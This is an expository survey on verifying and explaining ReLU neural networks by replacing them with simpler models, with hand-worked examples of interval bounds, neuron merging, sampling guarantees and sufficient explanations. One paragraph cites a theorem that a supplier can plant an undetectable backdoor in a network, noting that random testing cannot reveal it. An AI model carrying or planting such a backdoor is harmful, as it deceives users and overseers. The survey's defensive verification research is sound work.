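# Verifying and explaining deep neural networks by replacing them with simpler probabilistic or symbolic models

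## What it means to replace a neural network with a simpler model

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of one simple arithmetic step. Engineers choose its general shape, and a training procedure then adjusts its numerical settings until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network can recognise traffic signs, steer an aircraft away from a collision or continue a text, but nobody can run it on every possible input or tell what it will do by reading its very long list of settings.

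One way to verify or explain a neural network is to build a simpler model from it and study that model instead. The simpler model may be a smaller network, a logic circuit, a Bayesian network (a graph of random variables with a probability table for each), a finite automaton (a machine that moves between finitely many states as it reads symbols), a Markov chain (states with fixed probabilities of moving between them) or a short algorithm. *A Literature Review on Verification and Abstraction of Neural Networks* (Kanav, Křetínský and Rieder, 2025) describes this general approach, called abstraction, as a way to make it feasible to verify larger networks. However, what is true of the simpler model may not be true of the network, so the value of studying the model depends on how the two are related.

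### Layers, activations and ReLU

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a matrix of weights A, a vector of biases b and an activation function f. The layer turns an input vector x into f(Ax + b). Each component of the result belongs to one neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds its bias and applies f to the total. A feed-forward network is a sequence of layers in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. A neuron's activation is the number it produces on a particular input, and the network's state on that input consists of the activations of all its neurons. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, and its state is the vector it carries from one step to the next.

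Much of the verification literature concerns one activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Once we fix which ReLUs are active, the network's remaining computation is linear.

The following network is small enough to work by hand and will serve as a running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

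h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − 0.8·x2)

y = h1 + h2

At x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 1, the sum inside h1 is −0.1, so h1 is inactive and contributes 0. The sum inside h2 is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so h2 = 0.1 and y = 0.1.

### Properties, and why checking them is hard

A property consists of a precondition, which picks out a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy on all of them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked properties of 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes in the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores each possible advisory; the system chooses the one with the lowest score. One property is roughly that if the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet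 per second or more, then the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500. Infinitely many inputs meet that precondition, so no finite number of tests can prove that the property holds.

Other properties compare several runs. Bollig's fairness property requires the same decision for any two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines local robustness as requiring the correct class for every input within a small distance of one labelled input. A property that covers the whole input space would be more useful, but *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) points out that such properties are hard to write down for images and text, where a single pixel or feature has no clear meaning on its own.

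Katz and colleagues were also the first to prove that exact checking is hard. They showed that deciding whether some allowed input to a ReLU network leads to a given kind of output is NP-complete. For NP-complete problems, a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case. In the proof, they build a network that imitates a logical formula, so that an input of the required kind exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. The naive method tries every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. A network with n ReLUs has 2^n combinations, or about 2 × 10^90 for one ACAS Xu network.

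*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired gaps in the original argument. One gap was that Katz and colleagues had used an input as the quickly checkable solution without showing that a suitable input can always be written in reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. Given that pattern, a standard linear program settles the rest in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore lies in finding the pattern rather than in the continuous inputs, and the problem is tractable for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs.

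Simplifying the network in other ways does not help much. Sälzer and Lange showed that the hardness remains with just one layer, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) extends this result to networks four neurons wide with a single input between 0 and 1. The hardness also does not depend on precisely chosen weights. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) added small random noise to every weight and proved, under a standard complexity-theory assumption, that no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on every network perturbed this way.

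The most awkward result for replacing networks is that proving a replacement equivalent to the original can be as hard as verifying the original. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, lists both proving that a property holds for all inputs and proving that two ReLU networks compute the same function as co-NP-complete, which means that their complements are NP-complete. A plan to shrink a network, prove the small one equal to the large one and then verify the small one therefore faces the original difficulty in the equivalence proof. This is the difficulty in the worst case, and problems are often easier in practice. Katz and colleagues, for example, found that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs during a search. But methods that scale to a million neurons, such as those in Singh and colleagues' survey, give up exactness, and they use abstraction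 to do so in a controlled way.

### Abstractions

An abstraction of a network is a simpler model built from it, together with a map that relates the network's states to the model's states. The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. In abstract interpretation, an analyst replaces the exact set of values that a program's variables can take with a coarser description that a computer can handle. An abstraction function maps sets of exact values to descriptions, and a concretisation function maps a description to all the values that fit it.

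Singh and colleagues apply this to networks, with neurons in place of variables. Suppose two neurons have activations (0, 1) on one run and (3, −9) on another. The interval abstraction keeps only each neuron's lowest and highest values, which gives [0, 3] for the first and [−9, 1] for the second. Mapping these intervals back to activations gives every pair in the box they form, including (1, 0), which neither run produced. The abstraction loses information, but the box still contains both real pairs. Applying the network's next step to the intervals preserves this containment. If a neuron's value lies in [−9, 1], its ReLU lies in [0, 1], and repeating such steps gives an interval that is certain to contain the true output.

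An abstraction is sound for a given kind of property when every property of that kind that holds for the abstraction also holds for the network. The drawback of soundness is that a pair such as (1, 0) may break the property even though no run of the network reaches it, which the overview *Abstract Interpretation* calls a false alarm.

The mapping between a network and its simpler replacement matters as much as the replacement itself. *DeepAbstract* (2020) presents a method that merges neurons that behave similarly on some inputs and records which original neurons each merged neuron represents. With this record, a user can transfer a result from the small network back to the large one. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, keeps no such record, and *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (2023) rules it out for verification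 for that reason. This is right for proofs but too strict when a probabilistic conclusion is acceptable, since that requires only comparing the two networks' outputs.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Exact equivalence means that the model and the network give the same output on every input in a stated set. Bollig's notes contain a network with three hidden neurons whose output is max(x1, x2) for all real numbers x1 and x2, so that formula can replace the network.

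Soundness over a region is weaker because the model's outputs may differ from the network's, as long as any property proved for the model also holds for the network throughout the region. *An Abstraction Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, for example, builds a smaller network so that if a property holds for the smaller network, it also holds for the original. An input that violates the property on the smaller network but not on the original is called a spurious counterexample. It is removed by refinement, which means adding detail to the smaller network until the counterexample disappears.

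A statistical guarantee bounds the error rate, with a stated confidence, for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test samples. For example, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) shows that if n random samples from a region are all safe, then with confidence 1 − R^n, at most a fraction 1 − R of the region is unsafe.

Measured fidelity is how often the simpler model agreed with the network on a stated set of inputs or interventions. Bollig evaluates a second network, with the same shape as the max network but less tidy weights, at (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), and gets 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79. The formula max(x1, x2) is within 0.21 of the output each time, so with a tolerance of 0.25 its fidelity is three out of three, but this doesn't guarantee agreement on any other input.

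The same runs can support either a fidelity figure alone or a statistical guarantee, depending on how and when the tester chose the inputs.

### How many random samples are enough

Let p be the probability that a fixed network and a fixed simpler model disagree on an input drawn from a distribution D. Suppose we draw n inputs independently from D and compare the two outputs on each. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats draws of this kind as independent yes-or-no trials, which is valid as long as the network keeps no state between runs. The outputs agree on each draw with probability 1 − p, so the probability of seeing no disagreement in n draws is (1 − p)^n.

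Now suppose that the error rate exceeds the tolerated level, p > ε. The probability of a clean test is then below (1 − ε)^n. Because 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε), it is also below e^(−εn), and this is at most δ as soon as

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, ln(1000) is 6.908 and the right-hand side is 690.8, so 691 samples are enough. Solving (1 − ε)^n = δ without the exponential shortcut gives 688. *On The Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (2020) uses the same algebra for networks that define differential equations.

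The 99.9% confidence applies to the test, meaning that a model that disagrees with the network on more than 1% of inputs would pass less than once in a thousand attempts. The formula doesn't depend on the network's size, and the tester doesn't need access to its weights. Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra samples because δ enters the formula only through a logarithm. At ε = 0.01, a δ of one in a million takes 1,382 samples. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) uses the same logarithm in a related bound. Raising the precision takes many more samples, since a tenfold smaller ε requires ten times as many, 6,908 instead of 691. Even 1% may be a poor standard, since it allows 10,000 disagreements over a million uses.

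The derivation also assumes that the model was final before any inputs were drawn. If its builder adjusts it until it agrees with the network on all 691 inputs, those inputs no longer count as evidence, and the test needs 691 new ones.

All of this applies only to inputs drawn from D. Suppose the two models disagree whenever x1 is below 0.001 and nowhere else, and x1 is uniform between 0 and 1 under D. A test of 691 draws misses that strip about half the time, and the resulting conclusion that the error rate is at most 1% is then correct. But an adversary who finds the strip gets a disagreement on every attempt, and a broken sensor that always reports x1 as zero has the same effect. If a new distribution gives every set of inputs at most k times its probability under D, the error rate under the new distribution is at most kε. If no such k exists, the test gives no bound on that error rate.

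Even a region of errors this small may be easy to reach. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) describes networks trained to tell apart points from two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. The networks classified most random points correctly, but these points lay close to misclassified ones, so an adversary could cause an error by changing an input slightly.

The adversary may also have supplied the network. Wurm cites a theorem of Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off, so that no efficient test distinguishes the network from one without a backdoor. Sampling 691 random inputs is an efficient test, so it would not reveal the backdoor. A sound proof over a region avoids this weakness because it covers every input there, including the adversary's, but it does not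 cover inputs outside the region.

### Coverage and test coverage

Many abstractions account for only some of a network's inputs. An abstraction's coverage is the share of inputs for which its builder claims it describes the network at a stated fidelity. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe Anchors, a method of this type that explains one prediction with a decision rule and measures what fraction of the perturbed samples around the input match the rule. Neither coverage nor fidelity means much without the other. A rule list that agrees with the network 99% of the time on a twentieth of the inputs is not necessarily better than one that agrees 80% of the time on all of them, and a builder can often raise fidelity just by excluding inputs that the abstraction describes poorly. How much coverage human-readable models must lose to gain fidelity is an empirical question.

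Test coverage is the share of an abstraction's states or transitions that a set of test inputs exercises. It measures the tests, unlike coverage, which measures the explanation. If an automaton has 20 states and the tests reach 18 of them, test coverage is 90%, even if the automaton never agrees with the network. A single-state automaton reaches full state coverage on the first test but explains nothing. Testers want high test coverage because an unvisited state represents behaviour they have not examined.

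### What makes a model interpretable

Interpretability is harder to measure, so researchers usually rely on proxies such as the number of states in an automaton, nodes in a diagram or rules in a list. They also ask whether the parts have a meaning, for example whether a state represents "inside a quotation" rather than just a numbered cell of a partition.

Bollig's two networks have the same layers, the same activation functions and three hidden neurons each, but different weights. The first has weights of 1, −1 and 0, and a reader can quickly work out that it outputs the larger input. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what this network computes. Yet its output stays close to the maximum at all three inputs, and knowing that helps a reader understand the network more than counting its neurons does.

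Counting the parts of a model also leaves out the map from the network's activations to the model's states. An automaton with five states is small, but if each state stands for an irregular region in a space of several hundred activations, the builder has only moved the complexity from the automaton into the map.

Singh and colleagues note that individual neurons, unlike a program's variables, have no fixed meaning, so a proof of robustness can be correct and still depend on features that no person would accept as a reason. Their method, ProFIt, extracts the most important parts of such a proof and shows which input features they correspond to. The proofs for networks with standard training relied on spurious features that did not match human intuition. The proofs for networks trained for provability did not rely on these spurious features, but they also lacked some of the meaningful ones.

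## Bounds on outputs and smaller networks that enclose the original

Some sound abstractions leave the network unchanged and simplify only the sets of values that pass through it, as interval abstraction does. Other methods replace the network with a smaller one whose output is never below the original's.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation can bound the output of the example network from the previous section when x1 is between 0 and 1 and x2 is between 0.5 and 1. The sum inside h1 is x1 − x2, which ranges from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so after the ReLU h1 lies in [0, 0.5]. The same steps give [−0.8, 0.6] for the sum inside h2 and [0, 0.6] for h2. Adding the intervals for h1 and h2 puts y in [0, 1.1]. The upper bound is exact here because h1 and h2 both reach their maximum at the same input, (1, 0.5).

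Interval bounds are much looser when a later layer subtracts. Suppose the network had a second output, d = h2 − h1. Interval arithmetic gives a maximum of 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 and a minimum of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, but the true range is [0, 0.2]. The neuron h2 reaches 0.6 only at (1, 0.5), where h1 is 0.5, and interval arithmetic does not track which values occur together. In a deep network this extra width builds up from layer to layer, and the final interval may be too wide to prove anything.

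### Linear bounds

Linear bounds keep part of the missing information. DeepPoly, a widely used scheme, gives each neuron constant lower and upper bounds, plus lower and upper bounds that are linear functions of earlier neurons (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025, *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*). CROWN is a closely related scheme.

The weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLU needs an approximation. Let z be the sum inside a ReLU, and suppose z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the output is z, and if u ≤ 0, the output is 0, so neither case loses anything. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU may be active or inactive, and the verifier encloses it between two lines:

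α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l), for any fixed α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the bend. The gap between the lines contains values that the neuron never produces, which makes the bounds less precise. For h2, with l = −0.8 and u = 0.6, the upper line allows an output of 0.34 at z = 0, where the true output is 0.

To bound d = h2 − h1 from above, the verifier takes the upper line for h2 and the lower line for h1:

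d ≤ (3/7)·(x1 − 0.8·x2 + 0.8) − α·(x1 − x2).

With α = 3/7 the x1 terms cancel, which leaves (3/7)·(0.8 + 0.2·x2). This is at most 3/7, or about 0.43, which is better than 0.6 but still more than twice the true maximum. A common default sets the slope α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. For h1 the default is 0, which gives 0.6, the same bound as intervals give. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent.

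Branch-and-bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. If x1 ≥ x2, both neurons are active and d = 0.2·x2, which is at most 0.2. If x1 < x2, h1 is 0 and the sum inside h2 is below 0.2·x2, so d is at most 0.2. Together, the cases prove the exact bound. In the worst case the number of cases still doubles with each ReLU, but the verifier splits only where its bounds are too loose to prove or disprove the property.

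Every new activation function needs its own enclosing lines, and one wrong formula for them makes the whole verifier unsound. Gu and colleagues had language models propose these formulas and used an automated solver to check each one for all possible input bounds. When a formula failed, the model received a counterexample and a score for how far off the formula was. The method found sound bounds for HardSigmoid, a function with two bends. The authors knew of no previous DeepPoly formula for HardSigmoid that was sound for all input bounds.

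### What verifiers can handle in 2026

An annual competition runs verifiers on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

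The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allow changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, it settled only 123 of 200 problems. The transformer benchmark excludes easy images, so the two success rates are not comparable, but a network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The size of the input set also matters, because a larger set leaves more ReLUs undecided.

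Training also affects how much verifiers can prove. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained so that verifiers can prove them robust. The best of these on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, classifies 84% of unaltered test images correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN could prove robustness to changes of 2/255 per pixel value for 66% of the test images. For changes of 8/255, the corresponding network classifies 57% correctly and is provably robust on 35%. Even with networks trained this way, 5% of 60,000 proof attempts timed out after 1,000 seconds.

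### Merging neurons by their effect on the output

*An Abstraction Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* shrinks the network before passing it to a verifier. The method assumes a single output y and a property of the form "y is at most c", though adding a few neurons can put many other properties into this form. It seeks a smaller network whose output is at least as large as the original's on every input, so if the smaller network's output never exceeds c, the original's doesn't either.

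Merging arbitrary neurons would not achieve this. In the network with output d = h2 − h1, the outgoing weights are 1 and −1. A merged neuron with the sum of these weights would contribute 0 everywhere, although d reaches 0.2. The method therefore first classifies the hidden neurons by their effect on y, working backwards from the output. A neuron is increasing if raising its value can only raise y, and decreasing if raising its value can only lower y. If a neuron does both through different connections, the method replaces it with copies that keep all its incoming weights and divides its outgoing weights among them. Each copy then affects y in one direction and has outgoing weights of one sign. The new network computes the same function with at most four times as many hidden neurons.

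Two neurons in the same layer can now merge if they have the same effect on y and the same sign of outgoing weights. The merged neuron gets:

- for increasing neurons, the larger of the two incoming weights on each connection, and for decreasing neurons, the smaller;
- on each outgoing connection, the sum of the two outgoing weights.

In the example network, h1 and h2 are both increasing, with outgoing weights of 1. Their incoming weights are (1, −1) and (1, −0.8). The larger weight on each connection gives (1, −0.8), and the outgoing weights add up to 2, so the merged network is

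y′ = 2·ReLU(x1 − 0.8·x2).

The merged neuron's value is never smaller than h1 or h2, so twice that value is never smaller than their sum. Repeating such merges as often as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer, however wide the original was.

This argument needs nonnegative inputs. Raising a weight from −1 to −0.8 raises its product with x2 only if x2 is not negative. At x1 = 0 and x2 = −1, the original network outputs 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, but the merged one outputs 1.6, so a property proved on the merged network could fail on the original. Later layers meet the requirement because their inputs come from ReLUs, which never output negative numbers. For the first layer, a user can shift each input range to start at zero and adjust the biases to compensate. The adjusted biases then follow the same rule of taking the larger or the smaller value.

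### Verifying, checking and refining

Over the box used above, the merged network's maximum output is 2·(1 − 0.4) = 1.2, and the original's is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. Both maxima occur at (1, 0.5).

If the property is "y is at most 1.25", the verifier proves it on the merged network and stops. If it is "y is at most 1.05", the verifier can return (1, 0.5) as a counterexample. The original network outputs 1.1 on that input, so the counterexample is genuine and the property is false. If the property is "y is at most 1.15", the verifier can return (1, 0.5) again, but the original's output of 1.1 satisfies the property, so the counterexample is spurious and the merged network needs refinement.

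The method chooses which neuron to split off by comparing each original neuron with its merged neuron. It multiplies the difference in an incoming weight by the difference in the two neurons' values at the counterexample, and picks the neuron with the largest product. For h1, the weights on x2 differ by 0.2 and the values differ by 0.1 (0.5 and 0.6), so the product is 0.02. For h2, both differences are zero. Splitting off h1 restores the original network in this example, and the verifier then proves the property. In a larger network, most neurons would stay merged.

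The loop always ends, because in the worst case it restores the whole network. It can then take longer than verifying the original network directly. The example is too small to benefit from merging, since we had already shown using intervals alone that y is at most 1.1.

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) tries to avoid some refinement by adjusting the property along with the network. In its example, the input lies between 20 and 21, the network computes 34x, and the property is that the output is at most 800. Merging turns the network into 70x, which produces a spurious counterexample of 1,400 at x = 20. Interval bounds show that the original network's output is at most 714 and the merged network's is at least 1,400, so merging adds at least 686 to every output. The verifier can therefore raise the threshold by 686, to 1,486. The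 merged network never exceeds 1,470, which proves the original property without refinement.

However, the bound of 714 is already below 800, so it proves the property without any merged network. In general, let U be the upper bound on the original network and L the lower bound on the merged one, with L > U. The method raises the threshold from c to c + L − U. The merged output is at least L everywhere, so it can stay within the new threshold only if L ≤ c + L − U, which means U ≤ c. So raising the threshold leads to a proof only when the bound on the original network already proves the property, although it may help the verifier find genuine counterexamples sooner.

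The experiments fit this reading. Cohen and colleagues' method finished 2,674 queries, against 1,618 for merging with a fixed threshold. But on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the version that used intervals finished 397 queries, the same number as merging with a fixed threshold, while a version with tighter bounds finished 851. The comparison did not include a verifier that used the tighter bounds alone, so it cannot show that merging contributed to the gain.

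The verifier normally starts from scratch after each refinement. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, instead reuse results from its earlier runs. Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample on the merged network makes a certain merged increasing neuron active. Then no counterexample on the refined network can make both parts of that neuron active, because the merged neuron would have been active too. The verifier can skip that case from then on. This method requires modifying the verifier, whereas the original method works with any sound verifier.

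### The early results

The first experiments, published in 2020, used the ACAS Xu networks, which each have five inputs, 300 hidden neurons and five outputs. On 90 queries with a limit of 20 hours each, the verifier Marabou solved 35 alone and 58 with merging. On the queries solved both ways, merging cut the median time from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. Yet the networks on which Marabou reached answers with merging averaged 385 neurons, more than the original 310, because the preparation first multiplies the hidden neurons by up to four. The authors suggest that these networks were still easier to verify because many neurons remained merged.

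On local robustness queries, merging made the easy ones much faster but left more of the hard ones unsolved. Marabou alone solved 893 of 900 queries, while Marabou with merging solved only 805. On those 805, merging cut the median time from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds, and the final networks had 104 neurons on average.

These times are now mainly of historical interest. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. None of the published descriptions of the thirteen tools mentions merging neurons. The leading tools gained their speed from better bounds, better case splitting and graphics processors.

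### Other ways to merge

*DeepAbstract* runs the network on sample inputs, records each neuron's activations, and uses k-means clustering to group neurons with similar activations. From each group it keeps one neuron, leaves its incoming weights unchanged, and gives it the sum of the group's outgoing weights. It searches for a number of groups in each layer that keeps the smaller network's accuracy above a chosen level.

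The small network's output can be higher or lower than the original's. Suppose the samples are (1, 0.5) and (0.9, 1). On these samples, h1 has activations 0.5 and 0, and h2 has activations 0.6 and 0.1. If the method keeps h1, the small network is 2·ReLU(x1 − x2), which never exceeds 1.0 on the box. The property "y is at most 1.05" then holds for the small network but fails for the original. A user therefore has to add a bound on the error after merging.

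*DeepAbstract* derives such a bound from the distance between the neurons' lists of activations, which is 0.14 here. But its first error theorem covers only the sampled inputs. At (1, 1), which was not sampled, the original outputs 0.2 and the small network outputs 0, so the error exceeds 0.14. A proof for the whole box needs a bound on h2 − h1 that holds throughout it, such as the 0.2 found earlier by splitting cases. The method scales better than the experiments on ACAS Xu might suggest. It handled networks with thousands of neurons and 784 inputs, and in some cases cut verification times from thousands of seconds to hundreds.

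Prabhakar and Afzal's interval neural networks (2019) avoid errors in one direction by keeping a range for each weight. Merging h1 and h2 this way gives x2 a weight range of [−1, −0.8]. The output at (1, 0.5) is then the interval [1.0, 1.2], which contains the true value of 1.1. According to *DeepAbstract*, the original work merged neurons at random and tested the method only on ACAS Xu.

Ladner and Althoff's method, from 2023, merges neurons whose values have similar bounds over the chosen input set. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method deletes the merged neurons, multiplies their intervals by their outgoing weights, and adds the result to the next layer's bias, which becomes an interval. In the example, h1 lies in [0, 0.5] and h2 in [0, 0.6], so deleting both leaves a network that outputs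 [0, 1.1] for every input. This proves that y is at most 1.15, but it only repeats the interval bound. The method is most useful for neurons that hardly vary over the input set. Its result is valid only for that set, whereas merging by larger weights gives a network that is valid for all nonnegative inputs.

None of these methods makes a network easier to understand. A neuron built from the larger of each pair of weights generally computes something that no neuron in the original computes, because it only has to be large enough. It is also tied to one property, since a neuron that raises one output may lower another. A network of 104 merged neurons is therefore little easier to interpret than the original 300. Merged networks can still help to compute explanations in terms of the inputs, as the next section describes.

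### Proofs that another program can check

These guarantees assume that the verifier has no bugs. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but users have to trust a claim that no counterexample exists unless the verifier also produces a proof. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Most of the failures came from one tool with a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The winner had one failure, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

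Some errors may also have gone unnoticed. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that it had proved all 200 properties, while the winner reported 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's results may be correct, but the competition could not confirm them. Checking matters more as AI writes more of the verifiers' code. Ladner and colleagues note that the runner-up, Vibecheck, was created with Claude Code in two months; it had no incorrect results.

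Earlier proof-producing verifiers did not support merged networks. Elboher and colleagues propose a two-part proof. The first part shows that the merged network encloses the original, and the second shows that the property holds on the merged network. For the running example, the first part would compare the weights −1 and −0.8 and use the fact that x2 is not negative. The second would show that 2·ReLU(x1 − 0.8·x2) is at most 1.2 on the box. A checker can confirm each part separately and combine them.

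The published rules cover Ladner and Althoff's method of merging neurons. For each layer, the checker confirms that the merged network's weights are the original weights with the right rows and columns deleted, and that the new interval bias equals the deleted neurons' intervals multiplied by their outgoing weights. Marabou can already produce proofs for ordinary networks, and the authors show how to express an interval bias in its language, either as two inequalities or as an extra input with a limited range. Marabou's proofs grow with the number of case splits, so a smaller network should have a shorter proof.

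An automatic checker would reject one step in the paper's own worked example, which shows why checking is worthwhile. The step adds −5·[0.18, 0.22], [1.4, 2] and [−0.55, −0.45] and reports [−0.05, 0.45], but interval arithmetic gives [−0.25, 0.65]. The paper describes work in progress that had not yet been implemented or tested, so the reduction in proof length is still a prediction. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is for every solver to produce proofs.

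Even a checked proof usually applies to exact arithmetic, but a computer runs the network with rounded numbers. An output very close to the threshold can therefore fall on the wrong side of it in practice.

### A statistical margin instead of a proof

DeepPAC (2022) gives up soundness to scale to larger networks. It draws random inputs from a region, fits an affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant) to the network's outputs, and adds an error margin. It needs only the network's outputs, not its internal structure.

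The guarantee is easiest to derive when one batch of samples fixes the function and a fresh batch fixes the margin. Suppose the first batch leads to

g(x) = 0.8·x1 − 0.6·x2 + 0.28

for the example network on the same box. We then draw 691 new inputs and take the largest difference between y and g as the margin. Consider the 1% of inputs with the largest differences. The margin can be too small for more than 1% of inputs only if all 691 draws miss this group, and the chance of that is below one in a thousand, as in the previous section. If the same samples fix both the function and the margin, the method needs more of them, and the number grows with the number of coefficients.

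The true largest difference on the box is 0.32, which occurs at (1, 0.5) and two other points. Random draws rarely land very close to these points, so the margin might come out as 0.317. Since g is at most 0.78, the method would then give an upper bound of 1.097 on y. The statistical claim is correct, because the difference exceeds the margin on only about 0.14% of the box. But y is 1.1 at (1, 0.5), so the bound does not hold for every input.

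Some verifiers in the competition make similar trade-offs. NNV includes a sampling method that handles larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox searches for extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation, which its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". It got two answers wrong on a benchmark of image generators.

An affine model is easy to read because each coefficient shows how much one input raises or lowers the output. But a margin of 0.32 is large for an output between 0 and 1.1, and the model leaves out the bends where the ReLUs switch. More importantly, the guarantee is statistical, so it does not cover inputs that an adversary chooses.

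## Explanations proved on a reduced network

Merged networks can speed up the search for an explanation in terms of the original inputs. The explanation is a set of input features, such as some of an image's pixels, whose values are enough to determine the network's answer.

### Sufficient explanations and how to find one

Take a network f, an input x, and a range within which each feature may vary. A set S of features is a sufficient explanation if f keeps its prediction whenever the features in S keep their values:

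for every x′ in the range, if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f assigns x′ the same class as x.

Such a set is also called an "abductive explanation" or a "robust explanation". *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) calls it a "sufficient reason" and derives it from a compiled logic circuit.

The set of all features is always sufficient but explains nothing, so researchers look for a minimal explanation, which stops being sufficient if any one feature is removed.

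Suppose the example network y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 − 0.8·x2) assigns one class when y is below 1 and another otherwise, and that free features can take any value in [0, 1]. At the input (0.3, 0.6), y is 0.

- With x1 fixed at 0.3, y is largest at x2 = 0, where it is 0.6. Fixing x1 is therefore sufficient.
- With x2 fixed at 0.6, y is largest at x1 = 1, where it is 0.4 + 0.52 = 0.92. Fixing x2 is also sufficient.
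- With both features free, y reaches 2 at (1, 0), so the empty set is not sufficient.

This prediction has two minimal explanations, {x1} and {x2}, with no feature in common. Minimal explanations can also differ in size. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features where {x1} and {x2, x3} are both minimal explanations.

The standard greedy search starts with every feature in S. For each feature in turn, it uses a verifier to check whether S would still be sufficient without that feature, and removes the feature if so. A single pass is enough, because a feature that cannot be removed from S still cannot be removed once S is smaller. But a 28 × 28-pixel greyscale image takes 784 queries, and each query is an instance of the NP-complete problem from the first section. The result also depends on the order of the features. In the example, the search returns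 {x2} if it tests x1 first and {x1} if it tests x2 first.

### Proving sufficiency on a merged network

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) run most of these queries on smaller networks. For each query, they build a merged network with Ladner and Althoff's method, which replaces merged neurons with intervals, so the network outputs an interval for each class. A set S counts as sufficient on the merged network if, for every allowed input, the predicted class's lower bound is at least as high as every other class's upper bound.

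Their main proposition is that if S is sufficient on the merged network, it is also sufficient on the original. The proof goes through the network layer by layer and shows that the merged network's intervals always contain the original's values. The original's score for the predicted class is then at least the lower end of its interval, which is at least the upper end of any other interval, which is at least the original's score for that class. (The definition allows ties, so a strict inequality would be safer.)

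The converse fails because two intervals can overlap even though the original's scores never change order.

The merged network from the previous section, y′ = 2·ReLU(x1 − 0.8·x2), which is never below y, shows both cases. With x1 fixed at 0.3, y′ is at most 0.6, which proves that {x1} is sufficient. With x2 fixed at 0.6, y′ reaches 1.04 at x1 = 1, so the proof fails, although {x2} is sufficient on the original. (Ladner and Althoff's method would succeed here, since its intervals give the exact maximum of 0.92, but intervals become looser in deeper networks.)

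When a proof fails, Bassan and colleagues' algorithm keeps the feature in the explanation if the counterexample is genuine. If the counterexample is spurious, as (1, 0.6) is here, the algorithm refines the merged network and tries again. The merged network starts with 10% of the original's neurons, and each refinement adds another 10%. For the next feature, the algorithm starts with the network size that last worked, because queries get harder as more features become free.

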